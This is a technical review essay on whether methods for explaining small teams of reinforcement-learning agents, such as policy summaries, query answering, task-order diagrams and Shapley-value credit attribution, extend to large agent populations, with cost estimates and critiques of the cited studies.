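# Whether methods for explaining small teams of AI agents work for large populations of them

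## What it takes to explain many interacting agents

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Many jobs need several agents in the same environment. For example, robots share a warehouse floor, controllers run neighbouring traffic lights, and language models pass parts of an office task to one another. A small branch of AI research develops methods for explaining to people what such groups do and why. Most of this work concerns teams, meaning fixed sets of up to about twenty agents, in gridworlds, games and driving simulators. It is still unclear how much of it carries over to populations, meaning hundreds of interacting agents or more.

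### A team of three robots

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses a small example. Three robots, one flying and two on the ground, work in a gridworld, a map of square cells. They have to rescue a victim, put out a fire and clear an obstacle. The flying robot and one ground robot must rescue the victim together, and clearing the obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can fight the fire alone, but a wall and the obstacle stand in the way. At each step, a robot can wait, move, rescue the victim, fight the fire or remove the obstacle.

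A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into one of those five actions. A joint policy for all the robots takes the joint state (x¹, …, xᴺ), with one entry per agent, and returns a probability for every joint action (a¹, …, aᴺ). A program learns these policies through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way in a shared environment. Often the whole team receives a single reward for the results of its actions, so the reward doesn't show which agents earned it.

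A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and messages in one run. In the trained team's most likely run, the flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots clear the obstacle, and the flying robot then puts out the fire. This order is easy to see when one log covers all the robots. It is harder to see when each robot has its own policy and sees only the cells around it, which Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Each log then records only one robot's states, actions and rewards. The logs share no common clock, so if two robots finish separate tasks, we can't tell from the logs which task came first.

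A large language model could run the same robots. *Persona-Based Requirements Engineering for Explainable Multi-Agent Educational Systems* (2026) is one of many papers that list the usual parts of a language-model agent as planning, tool calling, memory and actions. Such an agent would read the map as text, look up what it did earlier, write a plan, call a "move" tool and perhaps message a ground robot for help. Its trajectory would therefore contain many sentences, some of which already look like explanations.

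### What people want explanations for

Explanations can help people predict what a team will do. A rescue worker who knows the order in which the robots will take their tasks can plan around them, or send help to the task they will reach last. Explanations can also help with debugging. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) want to catch "Clever Hans" biases, where an agent has learned a cue that merely happened to go along with reward. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner. After a failed rescue, people will also want an explanation that shows which robot was responsible, and the survey *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence* lists accountability among the concerns about opaque teams.

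Another task is oversight, which means noticing that something is wrong before anyone has a specific question. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) describes company governance staff who worry about agents that use too many resources, duplicate existing functions and run without adequate monitoring. These problems can arise even when no individual agent's decision is at fault.

A forecast can be useful even if it is right for the wrong reason, but assigning blame for the wrong reason is unjust. It therefore matters whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies what produced the behaviour, or only plausible. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reports a similar distinction from the wider literature between fidelity, which is whether an explanation matches the model's decision process, and persuasibility, which is whether it satisfies the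 user.

Suppose the flying robot's network has learned to hover next to walls, because in training the victims always lay next to them. When the robot hovers beside a victim near a wall, an onlooker might say it is waiting for a ground robot, because a rescue needs two. This explanation is false, but it fits everything the onlooker can see, and nothing in the log contradicts it. Researchers could discover the error by moving the victim to open ground. They have to rely on indirect checks of this kind because, as Poupart and colleagues point out, they seldom have a correct explanation to compare with. Large numbers probably make the problem worse, since among a thousand agents there will nearly always be some subset whose behaviour fits whatever explanation a researcher has in mind.

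### Counting joint actions

With five actions each, N agents have 5ᴺ joint actions. Three robots have 125, few enough to list by hand. Nineteen have about 1.9 × 10¹³, and a computer checking a million a second would take about 220 days to check them all for one state. For a thousand agents, the count has 699 digits. The number of states grows in the same way. On a map of 18 cells, three robots that may share a cell can be arranged in 5,832 ways.

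This arithmetic is correct, but it counts everything the agents could do, and a trained team does very little of that. The record of what they actually did grows far more slowly, by N actions per step. The number of messages grows at a rate between the two. *s³* (2026), a study of cooperating language-model agents, notes that when every agent broadcasts to all the others, one round produces N(N−1) deliveries: 6 for three agents, 342 for nineteen, and 999,000 for a thousand. In its set-up, an agent receives at most 16 messages each time it checks, so with nineteen agents one check can't cover the 18 messages sent to it in a round, and it may act without having read them all.

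The number of possible joint behaviours grows exponentially with the number of robots, which is a problem for any method that reasons over all of them. A method that reads the log of what happened only has to handle a long log, which is a much milder problem. But the log doesn't show what would have happened had one robot acted differently, so answering that question means reasoning over possible behaviours again.

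Difficulty depends on more than the number of agents. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) observes that some benchmarks with fewer agents are harder to scale than others with more, because difficulty also depends on how much the agents rely on one another, how much they must communicate and how varied their abilities are.

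### Four changes that "scaling" runs together

The simplest change is to add more agents of the same kind, such as a hundred identical ground robots. A run can then unfold in many more ways, so a single run is a poor guide to what the robots will do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents across their boundaries, adds that repeated runs from exactly the same state will not always end the same way. However, because the robots are interchangeable, one description of the policy covers all of them.

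A method designed for identical agents can leave out an agent's contribution when the agents differ. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that condenses recorded runs into a short list of joint actions, assuming identical agents with a shared set of actions. To keep the list short, the method retains an action in a given interval only if at least M agents perform it, where the user sets M. This filter is sensible for a squad of similar units. But in the search-and-rescue team, the flying robot puts out the fire alone, so setting M to two would omit its action from the explanation.

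Agents may also keep learning after deployment. Each then adapts to others that are adapting to it, so one robot's behaviour can shift because another robot changed. An explanation drawn from Monday's logs describes Monday's policies, so it may be wrong by Thursday even if it was faithful at the time.

Finally, the population may be open, meaning that its agents differ, change, join and leave, and no one party controls or records them all. *Risks and Controls* notes that even the boundary of the system is hard to draw when agents and the links between them may change during deployment. An explainer then doesn't know whose actions belong in the explanation, and lacks records of some agents that do belong. Past behaviour also becomes a weaker guide to future behaviour. *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies trained on a fixed dataset often fail with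 combinations of agents that were not in it.

A thousand identical agents with frozen policies and complete logs may well be easier to explain than a dozen that differ, learn, and join or leave the system. Claims that a method "scales" usually cover only the number of agents, not these other factors.

### Learning at scale and explaining at scale

Training methods can already handle large numbers of agents. Geng and colleagues list an experiment in which reinforcement learning controlled 2,510 traffic signals. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 agents that manage electricity demand under a shared limit on the grid's capacity. Agents of the same kind share one policy, trained once. Its inputs are the agent's own state and a number λ, which works roughly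 like a price and rises when the group draws too much power. Neighbours exchange their values of λ until they approximately agree. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas methods that train with a central overview can handle only dozens.

This is possible because the method assumes that no agent's action affects another agent's state, so the agents interact only through the shared limit. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes multi-robot coordination. The assumption fails for the search-and-rescue team, for example, when two robots clear an obstacle for a third. The structure that makes training efficient would also make the system fairly easy to describe, as one policy per kind of agent and one price. Most groups that people want explained lack this structure.

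In their experiments, agents that could not exchange λ still kept within the grid's capacity, but only by postponing demand indefinitely. A supervisor who monitored only the load would have thought the system was working. Training had produced a thousand functioning policies but no explanation of what the agents were doing jointly.

### Four tests for an explanation

The easiest test to apply is how much more time and memory a method needs as the number of agents grows. For some methods, running time increases in proportion to the number of agents. For others, the work doubles or triples with each additional fact they track about each agent.

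A computer can quickly produce a correct explanation that is still too long for anyone to finish reading. In 2026, Boggess and colleagues produced a summary diagram with 8 nodes for nine robots with seven tasks. The baseline, which drew a graph for each robot and set the graphs side by side, had 534 nodes.

Wai and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their explanation by running it as a strategy in a combat game. It won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the original policy. This is good evidence that the short list of joint actions in the explanation is enough to reproduce the policy's win rate, but weaker evidence about why the policy wins, because two teams can win equally often for different reasons.

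The remaining test is whether a person can use the explanation to answer questions about the agents correctly. How much people like an explanation doesn't always reflect how well they can use it. In the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues, participants answered far more questions correctly with charts than with animations, but rated both about the same on most scales.

*From Features to Actions* (2026) proposes a somewhat different list for language-model agents: scope (one step or a whole trajectory), grounding in observable evidence, faithfulness, and auditability. Grounding and auditability are largely ways of letting someone check faithfulness. The list omits the length of an explanation and the resources needed to produce it, which matter much more for a thousand agents than for one agent's run. The tests also conflict with each other. Saulières describes this trade-off for decision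 trees that imitate a trained agent, where simpler trees copy the agent less accurately, and there is no obvious reason why explanations of groups would avoid it.

### The sizes tested so far

Recent surveys show that explaining several agents at once is a minor part of the field. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and counts 175 works that explain a policy, 89 that explain a single action and only 11 that explain a sequence of interactions. Explanations of sequences matter most for teams, because cooperation consists of who did what in which order. He also finds that relatively few works include a user study. Poupart and colleagues call interpretability in the multi-agent branch of the field "anecdotal". *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence* arranges methods in four levels, from individual behaviour up to system-level performance, and lists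 evaluation standards as a key challenge.

These surveys sort methods by what they explain and how, not by how many agents they can handle. Geng and colleagues tabulate team sizes across about 120 papers, but for training rather than explanation. Even the usual training benchmarks are small, with 2 to 27 agents in the most popular StarCraft II suite, up to 11 in simulated football, and 2 or 3 in the cooking game Overcooked.

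For research on explanation, team sizes have to be taken from individual papers. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues computed explanations for 2 to 19 agents, and 19 was the most the warehouse simulator allowed. Their 2026 paper goes up to 9. The people who judged the results saw smaller teams. The sample questions from 2022 involve three robots, and in the later study, participants answering "when" questions saw a map with four agents and four tasks, according to the 2025 preprint of *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

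## Summaries and answers computed from a simplified model of the team

In 2022, Boggess and colleagues were able to explain a team of nineteen warehouse robots because they computed every explanation from a much smaller model of the team's behavior, rather than from the trained policy itself. They built this model by observing the trained team at work. The explanations therefore depend on what goes into the model, which a person decides by hand.

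### Building the model

The person starts by choosing features, which are yes/no questions about a robot. The search-and-rescue example has six, which record whether the robot detects each of three tasks and whether it has completed each one. A robot detects a task only from a neighbouring cell. The model leaves out everything else about the robot, including its position, its route and whatever its network is computing. Six answers for each of three robots make 18 bits, which allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, of which the trained team reached only 63.

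Next, a program runs the trained team and translates each step into these terms. When the robots pass from one combination of answers to another, the program adds a transition to the model, labelled with their joint action. It uses the frequency of each transition as its probability. The result is a multi-agent Markov decision process, a standard model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. For the three robots, it has 63 states and 577 transitions, still far too many to read.

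The summary comes from the most probable path through the model from the start to a state where all the tasks are done. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if each step with probability p is given the length −log p, the most probable path is the shortest one. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds it in time that grows at most with the square of the number of states. In the example, the path has 8 states, and in most of them the robots are only moving about. The program therefore keeps only the steps at which a robot finished a task and puts them in a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each step. Two robots with the same task in the same column did it together. Every chart took less than a second to compute, including the one for nineteen robots.

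The simplified model can contain paths that the team can't follow. Boggess and colleagues call the model sound because every transition in it corresponds to at least one step that the team took, but the steps in a path may come from different runs. Suppose the flying robot has a battery and no feature records its charge. In some runs it passes the obstacle on its way to the victim and arrives with too little charge left to fight the fire. In others it flies straight to the victim and then fights the fire. Both kinds of run go through the same abstract state, "victim rescued", so the model contains a path from obstacle to victim to fire that the robot can't complete. With more agents, the features leave out more facts, so there are more chances for this to happen.

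The probabilities may also be based on very few observations. The model for four search-and-rescue robots has 5,048 transitions, and evaluation stopped after at most 10,000 steps. If those steps are all the data, each transition occurred less than twice on average.

Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, the most probable path becomes rare as the team grows. If each robot independently follows its usual course 90% of the time, all three robots do so in 73% of runs and all nineteen in about 14%. For a thousand robots the figure is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A computer could still find the most probable path for a team that large, but a run that followed it would almost certainly never happen.

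### Questions about when, why not and what

A user can also ask, "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?" The program sorts the model's states into those where this happens and those where it doesn't, and writes each state as a row of yes/no values. It then looks for a minimal logical formula that is true of every row in the first group and no row in the second. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm does this by merging rows. For example, if the robot rescues the victim whether or not it detects the fire, with all other values equal, the algorithm removes fire detection from the formula. Sentence templates turn the remaining formula into English. Hayes and Shah used this procedure for single robots in 2017.

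The method gives an odd answer when it is applied unchanged to the three-robot team: the flying robot rescues the victim whenever it detects the victim, unless ground robot 1 is detecting both the fire and the obstacle. This answer may well fit the samples, but it leaves out what a user needs to know, which is that a ground robot has to help.

Boggess and colleagues therefore add a relevance filter. Someone who knows the domain enters the rule that a rescue requires the flying robot and one ground robot. For this question, the program then keeps only the two features about the victim and only the robots that could take part. It counts a state as a rescue only if the flying robot and a ground robot both perform the rescue action. The resulting answer is that the flying robot rescues the victim when it and either ground robot detect the victim.

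For "why not" questions, the program compares the state the user asks about with the states where the action does occur, and the formula lists what is missing. In one example from the user study, two robots left an obstacle in place because neither had detected it. For "what" questions, the program looks up the states that match the user's condition and counts the actions, without using a formula. For a flying robot beside the victim, the filter changes the answer from "it can rescue, move or wait" to "it will most likely rescue".

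The filter shortens the answer, but it also changes the question. For example, a badly trained flying robot might keep trying to rescue the victim alone. The unfiltered method counts these attempts as rescue actions. The filtered method groups them with cases where no rescue happens, because no ground robot took part, so a person debugging the team would miss the fault they were looking for. "What" questions have a similar problem. If whoever sets the filter treats only rescuing as relevant to the victim, the answer will be "rescue" even for a robot that usually waits.

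Users may also ask about the order of tasks, for example why two robots don't clear the obstacle before one of them fights the fire. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, translate such a question into a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually", and search the model for a path that satisfies it. If there is none, their program runs the real team again from the states that came closest to the user's plan and adds what it observes to the model. If there is still no such path, it reports what each failed task lacked, such as a partner or an earlier task. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that the extra runs are needed because a model built from samples may not contain everything the team can do. Their experiments used at most ten extra runs of 50 steps each, so an answer that the robots cannot do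 something means only that nobody has seen them do it, either in the original samples or in up to 500 additional steps.

### How the cost grows

Minimising the formula takes the most computation. With n yes/no variables, a condition can require each variable to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3ⁿ possible conditions. For N agents with |F| features each, n is N|F|, and Boggess and colleagues give the worst-case complexity as 3^(N|F|) / ln(N|F|). Three agents with six features each give about 1.3 × 10⁸, and adding a fourth agent multiplies this by more than 600. With the filter, N and |F| count only the relevant agents and features, so three relevant agents with two relevant features each give about 400.

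In this example, the saving comes entirely from dropping features. All three robots stay in the calculation because either ground robot might be the one that helps.

The 2022 experiments ran on an ordinary laptop, with a limit of one hour for each question. These are the results for "when" questions:

| Environment | Agents | States in the model | Transitions | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
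| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | 5,048 | over 1 hour | 0.03 s |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | 4,985 | over 1 hour | 0.07 s |
| Warehouse | 2 | 8 | 62 | 0.003 s | 0.003 s |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 387 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | 1,500 | over 1 hour | 3.9 s |
| Foraging | 2 | 5 | 13 | 0.001 s | 0.001 s |
| Foraging | 4 | 15 | 355 | 3.6 s | 0.001 s |
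| Foraging | 9 | 482 | 5,841 | over 1 hour | 0.2 s |

The method fails at four robots in search and rescue without the filter. With the filter, it answers every question within four seconds, and it answers "why not" and "what" questions about the nineteen robots in less than a tenth of a second. Boggess and colleagues conclude that their methods scale to large environments. The table supports that conclusion for computing time, with up to nineteen agents.

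The size of the model depends on how varied the team's behaviour is as well as on how many agents there are. Nineteen warehouse robots reach only 114 abstract states, while five search-and-rescue robots reach 839, so the warehouse team is an easier case than its size suggests. In the 2023 experiments, the model for five foraging agents was smaller than the one for four (152 states against 211) because the five took the same routes more often.

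It is also unclear what happens when many agents are relevant. Suppose the rescue team has a hundred ground robots, any of which could help with the victim. The filter then has to keep 101 robots with two features each, or 202 variables, and the worst-case bound is a number with 96 digits. The actual amount of computation can be far below the bound. In 2023, Boggess and colleagues tested nine agents with five tasks, which gave 45 variables and a bound of about 4 × 10²⁰. They answered the hardest question about these agents in 127 seconds, probably because the team reached only 132 states. Still, a filter that keeps nearly every agent does little to reduce the computation, and this will happen most often in populations of interchangeable agents.

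A better choice of features would avoid this problem. The single feature "some ground robot is beside the victim" could replace a hundred features about individual robots, but the answer would no longer identify which robot helped.

### Who supplies the filter

In search and rescue, the people who built the environment wrote the rule that a rescue takes two robots, so they can easily enter it again. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of her doctoral research, says that domain knowledge about possible cooperation counteracts the scaling problem. Someone observing a large population usually lacks that knowledge. Suppose deliveries in a warehouse with a thousand robots slow down every afternoon. The manager would need to know which robots' behaviour matters to the slowdown, which is most of what the manager is trying to find out.

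The main weakness in the claim of scalability is that the filter reduces computation by assuming which agents depend on which, and this gets harder to determine as the population grows. The method also can't report a dependency that nobody entered. For example, it can't report that the robot has learned to hover next to walls, because none of the six features describes walls and so no formula built from them can include walls, however many runs the program samples.

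*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) makes the related criticism that explanations from abstract models of the policy don't bring out the key interactions among agents. It cites a user study on robot navigation in which people wanted to know which agents were critical and which ones they affected. The criticism is a little harsh, since the charts do show which agents completed a task together, though not which agents influenced which others along the way.

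Part of the filter could probably come from data instead. The 2022 method assumes that robots who complete a task together are all rewarded at the same step, so a program could go through the samples, list which robots tend to share rewards, and use the list as a filter. That would recover the rule about rescues, but it would miss a robot that clears the way for another, because the helper earns nothing when the fire goes out.

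A program can detect help of that kind if someone defines it precisely. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) defines it for a grid game with coloured lasers. An agent helps another when it blocks a beam of its own colour while an agent of a different colour stands further along the same beam. A program can apply this rule to any recorded run and list each helper, each beneficiary and the time. This works without anyone saying in advance which agents will cooperate, but someone still has to know what cooperation looks like, and the rule can't be used in a game without lasers.

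A neural network could infer who interacts with whom, so that nobody has to specify it by hand, but the closest evidence is discouraging. Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, predicted the movements of people in traffic. They compared networks that inferred the interactions from data with networks that were given well-defined ones, such as who goes first at a junction. Inferring the interactions made the predictions worse more often than not, while well-defined interactions often clearly improved them. Predicting people is a different task from explaining robots, so this result is not conclusive, but it suggests that hand-written knowledge of interactions will be hard to replace.

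Features raise the same difficulty. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which describes a similar model for single agents, notes that people may not understand features that a program generates automatically. Its example is "sugar high" and "sugar low", separated by an arbitrary threshold that a decision tree picked. An explanation that uses such features would also have to explain what they mean.

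### Whether the answers match the team

None of the three papers by Boggess and colleagues measures how often an answer correctly predicts what the trained robots do. In an outside assessment, *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) rated the reliability of the 2022 explanations as high, on the grounds that they come directly from the module that generates the behaviour. They judged the method's design and ran no tests. They also noted that the answers describe likely paths rather than any particular run.

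The high rating seems too generous. The program uses a second, simpler model built from samples and never looks inside the policy. Boggess and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method then works with any training algorithm. But Winikoff and colleagues themselves say that explanations from a substitute model can differ from the real reasons. They say developers should test whether the two match, for instance by changing the supposed reason and checking that the behaviour changes too, and the 2022 method should be tested in this way.

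*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to a related method. This method also starts from hand-chosen features and recorded runs, then searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits the examples. Under one learned rule, a warehouse robot goes forward when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. The researchers measured how often the rules implied the action that the robot really took. For two robots in a warehouse with 32 shelves, the figure rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. It fell when they applied the same rules in a warehouse with 80 shelves.

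Rules that look sensible failed to account for about 70% of what two robots did. The rules for picking up a shelf did much better than those for moving, which is harder to capture in rules because a robot can replace one right turn with three left turns. These numbers don't carry over to the method of Boggess and colleagues, who use a different algorithm and ask about a few important actions rather than every movement. But the two methods have similar components, so someone should run the same check on theirs. Veronese and colleagues also use features such as "an agent to the east, within three cells", which don't name individual robots, so their list of features doesn't have to grow with the team.

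### When each robot has its own log

The 2022 model needs a record of all the robots' states at the same moment, which robots with separate policies and no shared clock don't produce. For these robots, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a preprint from November 2025, replaces the model with a diagram of the order in which they finished their tasks.

In the rescue team example, the flying robot's log lists the victim, then the fire. Ground robot 1's log lists only the obstacle, and ground robot 2's lists the victim, then the obstacle. The algorithm draws a starting point and goes through the logs one by one, adding a node for each new task. If a task already has a node, it adds the robot's name to that node, so a node with two names represents cooperation. It draws an arrow from each task to the next one in the same log. Finally, it deletes every arrow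 that a longer chain of arrows makes redundant, such as the one from the start straight to the obstacle. In the finished diagram, the victim comes first, followed by the obstacle and the fire in no fixed order.

Boggess and colleagues prove that such a diagram includes every task in the robots' logs and keeps each robot's tasks in the logged order. But the logs can lack important information. In this example, the obstacle stands between the robots and the fire, so it matters that the obstacle is dealt with first. No robot did both tasks, so neither the logs nor the diagram contains that order.

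This takes much less computation than the 2022 questions, at most of the order of N|T|² + |T|⁴ steps for N agents and |T| tasks. Nine robots with seven tasks give about 2,800, and a thousand robots with the same seven tasks would give only about 51,000. The computation grows faster with tasks than with agents, but even a thousand robots with a thousand tasks would need about 10¹² steps, which a computer can manage. A person could not read the resulting diagram of a thousand nodes. The experiments never combined many agents with many tasks. The nine-robot teams had seven or nine tasks, and the largest set, nineteen tasks, was for a team of four.

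To answer questions, the program collects diagrams from many runs, usually 100. For "when" questions, it checks which tasks the arrows place before or after the one the user asks about. It lists tasks with no such connection as uncertain conditions. Then, as before, it minimises a formula over features that a person has picked as relevant, and writes "must" for the certain conditions and "may" for the uncertain ones. In the paper's example, agents 2 and 4 can complete task C under these conditions: both agents must complete C, task A must be complete, and task B may need to be.

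Two of these three "musts" just repeat the question. The one about task A is informative, but it only means that A came before C in the sampled runs. The diagrams would look the same whether the agents do A first out of habit or because C is impossible without A.

### 153 conditions and 100 diagrams

The "may" conditions are an honest way to present missing information. In the warehouse with four robots and nineteen tasks, however, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions that might need to be met first, all of them uncertain. An answer like that is not much help, although the baseline method, which explains each robot separately and merges the results, did worse by giving 267 conditions and presenting them all as certain.

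Boggess and colleagues attribute this to highly asynchronous execution, and the diagrams make the cause fairly clear. They had 20 nodes and 19 arrows, just enough to give each task one predecessor. Shared tasks would normally link the robots' logs, with arrows arriving from two directions, but these diagrams had no such links. Each robot worked through its own list, and the method could not tell how the lists lined up in time.

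The program failed with only four robots because the robots had little to do with one another, which is also true of most pairs of agents in a large population. The failure is strange because four robots that work separately are easy to describe with four lists. A shared clock would let the program put all nineteen tasks in order, but any task that happened to finish early in every run would then begin to look like a requirement for the later ones.

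In search and rescue with nine robots and seven tasks, the program produced a different diagram for each of 100 runs. There would have to be about 7,000 equally likely diagrams for 100 runs to have an even chance of producing no repeats, and more if some diagrams were likelier than others. Boggess and colleagues suggest reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but here each diagram appeared in only 1% of runs.

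They also see structural regularity in the fact that the 100 diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows. This is weak evidence, because "victim, then fire" and "fire, then victim" have the same number of arrows, and so do two diagrams in which different robots carry out the rescue. A user who learns that a run belongs to the type with eight arrows knows almost nothing about what the robots did.

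### What people were shown

All the user studies favour the new explanations. In 2022, 116 participants saw the three-robot team. On average, they answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations. They answered 5.2 of 6 correctly with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. The filtered answers had an advantage because they contained rules of cooperation that someone had typed in. The comparison therefore shows that people predict a team better when they know which robots have to work together, but not that the method discovered those rules. In 2023, 88 people answered questions about the order of tasks (the published example has three robots). They got 3.1 of 4 right with the new explanations and 0.6 with an adapted single-agent method.

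For separate logs, 20 people answered on average 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with side-by-side graphs of each robot. The paper's text doesn't state how many robots they saw. The summaries they read covered the three most frequent plans, with a table of which robot did which task and a list of ordering rules in place of the diagrams. Another 21 people tested the "must" and "may" answers, using the four-robot map for "when" questions. They did significantly better than with the baseline on all three kinds of question and took no longer.

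Nobody has tested whether a person can use the answer about nineteen warehouse robots, or the one with 153 uncertain conditions. Boggess lists presenting many agents as a separate difficulty and expects answers from separate logs to become long and repetitive. She plans to have language models condense them, but notes that the models might alter crucial information.

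## Dividing credit and blame among agents

A chart can show that two robots rescued a victim together without showing how much each contributed. Attribution methods quantify these contributions by dividing a joint result, such as a team's reward or the damage from a failure, into shares for individual agents. A developer can use the shares to look for an agent that contributes nothing, and an investigator can use them as a starting point for assigning blame.

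### The Shapley value

Most of these methods build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting what a group of players earns together. Suppose the agents join a team one at a time. An agent's contribution is the change in the team's result when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over every possible joining order.

Many orders have the same agents arriving before agent i. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how merging these orders gives the usual formula:

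φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a coalition, meaning any set of agents that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the result it achieves on its own. The sum runs over all such coalitions. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In the search-and-rescue team, a rescue needs the flying robot and either ground robot. The three robots can arrive in six orders. In four of them, the flying robot arrives after at least one ground robot and so makes the rescue possible. In the other two, the flying robot arrives first, and the ground robot that arrives second makes the rescue possible. The flying robot's share of the credit is therefore 2/3, and each ground robot's is 1/6.

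According to *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Shapley value is the only method with four desirable properties. The shares add up to the whole result. Agents that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares, and an agent that never changes anything gets zero. If two results are added together, each agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two. These properties also appeal to people who want to divide blame fairly, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several proposals for doing so with Shapley values.

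A fair division can still be a poor explanation. Suppose three robots worked separately and earned 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the reward. Their Shapley values would be the same as the rescue team's, although none needed the others. Someone who saw only the shares could not tell that a rescue takes two robots.

### Shares in trained teams

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, applied the Shapley value to teams trained by reinforcement learning. They defined v(S) as the reward the whole team collects in an episode (one complete run of the game) when only the agents in S follow their trained policies. The other agents do nothing, act at random, or copy an action from a randomly chosen member of S.

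An exact calculation has to cover all 2ᴺ coalitions of N agents, which is about a million for 20 agents and about 10⁷⁷ for 256. Each coalition also needs many episodes because the outcome varies between them. Heuillet and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 coalitions for each agent and ran each one with and without that agent.

They tested this on three predators chasing a prey. When the predators had different speeds, their shares followed the same order as their numbers of catches. With equal speeds, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. With different speeds, the gap was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose exact share was close to zero.

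In a second game, six agents picked apples, and one of them received a share of the credit near zero. It wandered the map without harvesting anything. When Heuillet and colleagues removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. This is better evidence than the match with catches, because the near-zero share implied that removing the agent would barely change the reward, and the test could have shown otherwise.

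With five agents, 1,000 samples took about ten hours on a six-core processor. Each sample requires two episodes per agent, so 256 agents would need 512,000 episodes, or about three weeks at the same speed. Larger teams probably also need more samples. The paper's claim that complexity is independent of the number of agents is true only of the computation per agent.

Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge that their values are averages over many episodes and can't explain a particular episode, which is usually what people want explained after a failure. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does explain single runs, in simulated economies, markets and social networks of 10 or 20 language-model agents. It treats every recorded action as a player. To remove an action, the researchers rerun the simulation with a substitute that experts have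 marked as safe.

The experiments use a sample size of 1,000, which gave nearly exact values in a check with four agents and five steps, or 20 actions. The full runs contain roughly 270 to 410 actions, far too many to compute exact values for comparison.

### Cheaper substitutes

Removing one agent at a time takes only N comparisons. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) does this at every step of a run. The program makes a copy of the environment for each agent, has that agent do nothing in its copy, and records how much lower the team's reward is. An agent's importance is the average of these differences.

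In foraging and warehouse tasks with four agents, this measure correlated strongly with the Shapley value. It also correlated with each agent's own reward, which the agents never saw. Mahjoub and colleagues timed the method on teams of 2 to 50 agents. The exact Shapley calculation took about two hours for one step with 20 agents.

The comparison covers only one step, which causes two problems. When two ground robots clear an obstacle together, each gets credit for the whole obstacle, because it would have stayed in place without either of them. But neither gets any credit when the flying robot later passes through the gap and puts out the fire. Removing an agent for the whole run would capture this delayed effect, but it would give both ground robots no credit for the rescue, since either could replace the other.

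*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) introduces EMAI, a method that trains a second set of agents to estimate how important each original agent is. Each original agent is given a "masking agent", which decides at every step whether to replace the original's action with a random one. The masking agents earn a bonus for each action they replace, but training penalises them if the team's total reward moves away from its usual level. They therefore learn to replace important agents' actions less often, so a low probability of masking indicates high importance.

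Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks from StarCraft, simulated football and a particle game. At each step, they randomised the action of the agent that EMAI rated highest and compared the effect on reward with that of randomising the action of an agent picked by chance. In a StarCraft battle with nine units of three types, EMAI's choice had 4.3 times the effect of a random choice. In the largest battle, with 27 identical marines, the ratio was 1.6, while the three competing methods scored between 0.7 and 1.1, about the same as chance. Over all seven tasks, EMAI scored 11% to 118% higher than its competitors.

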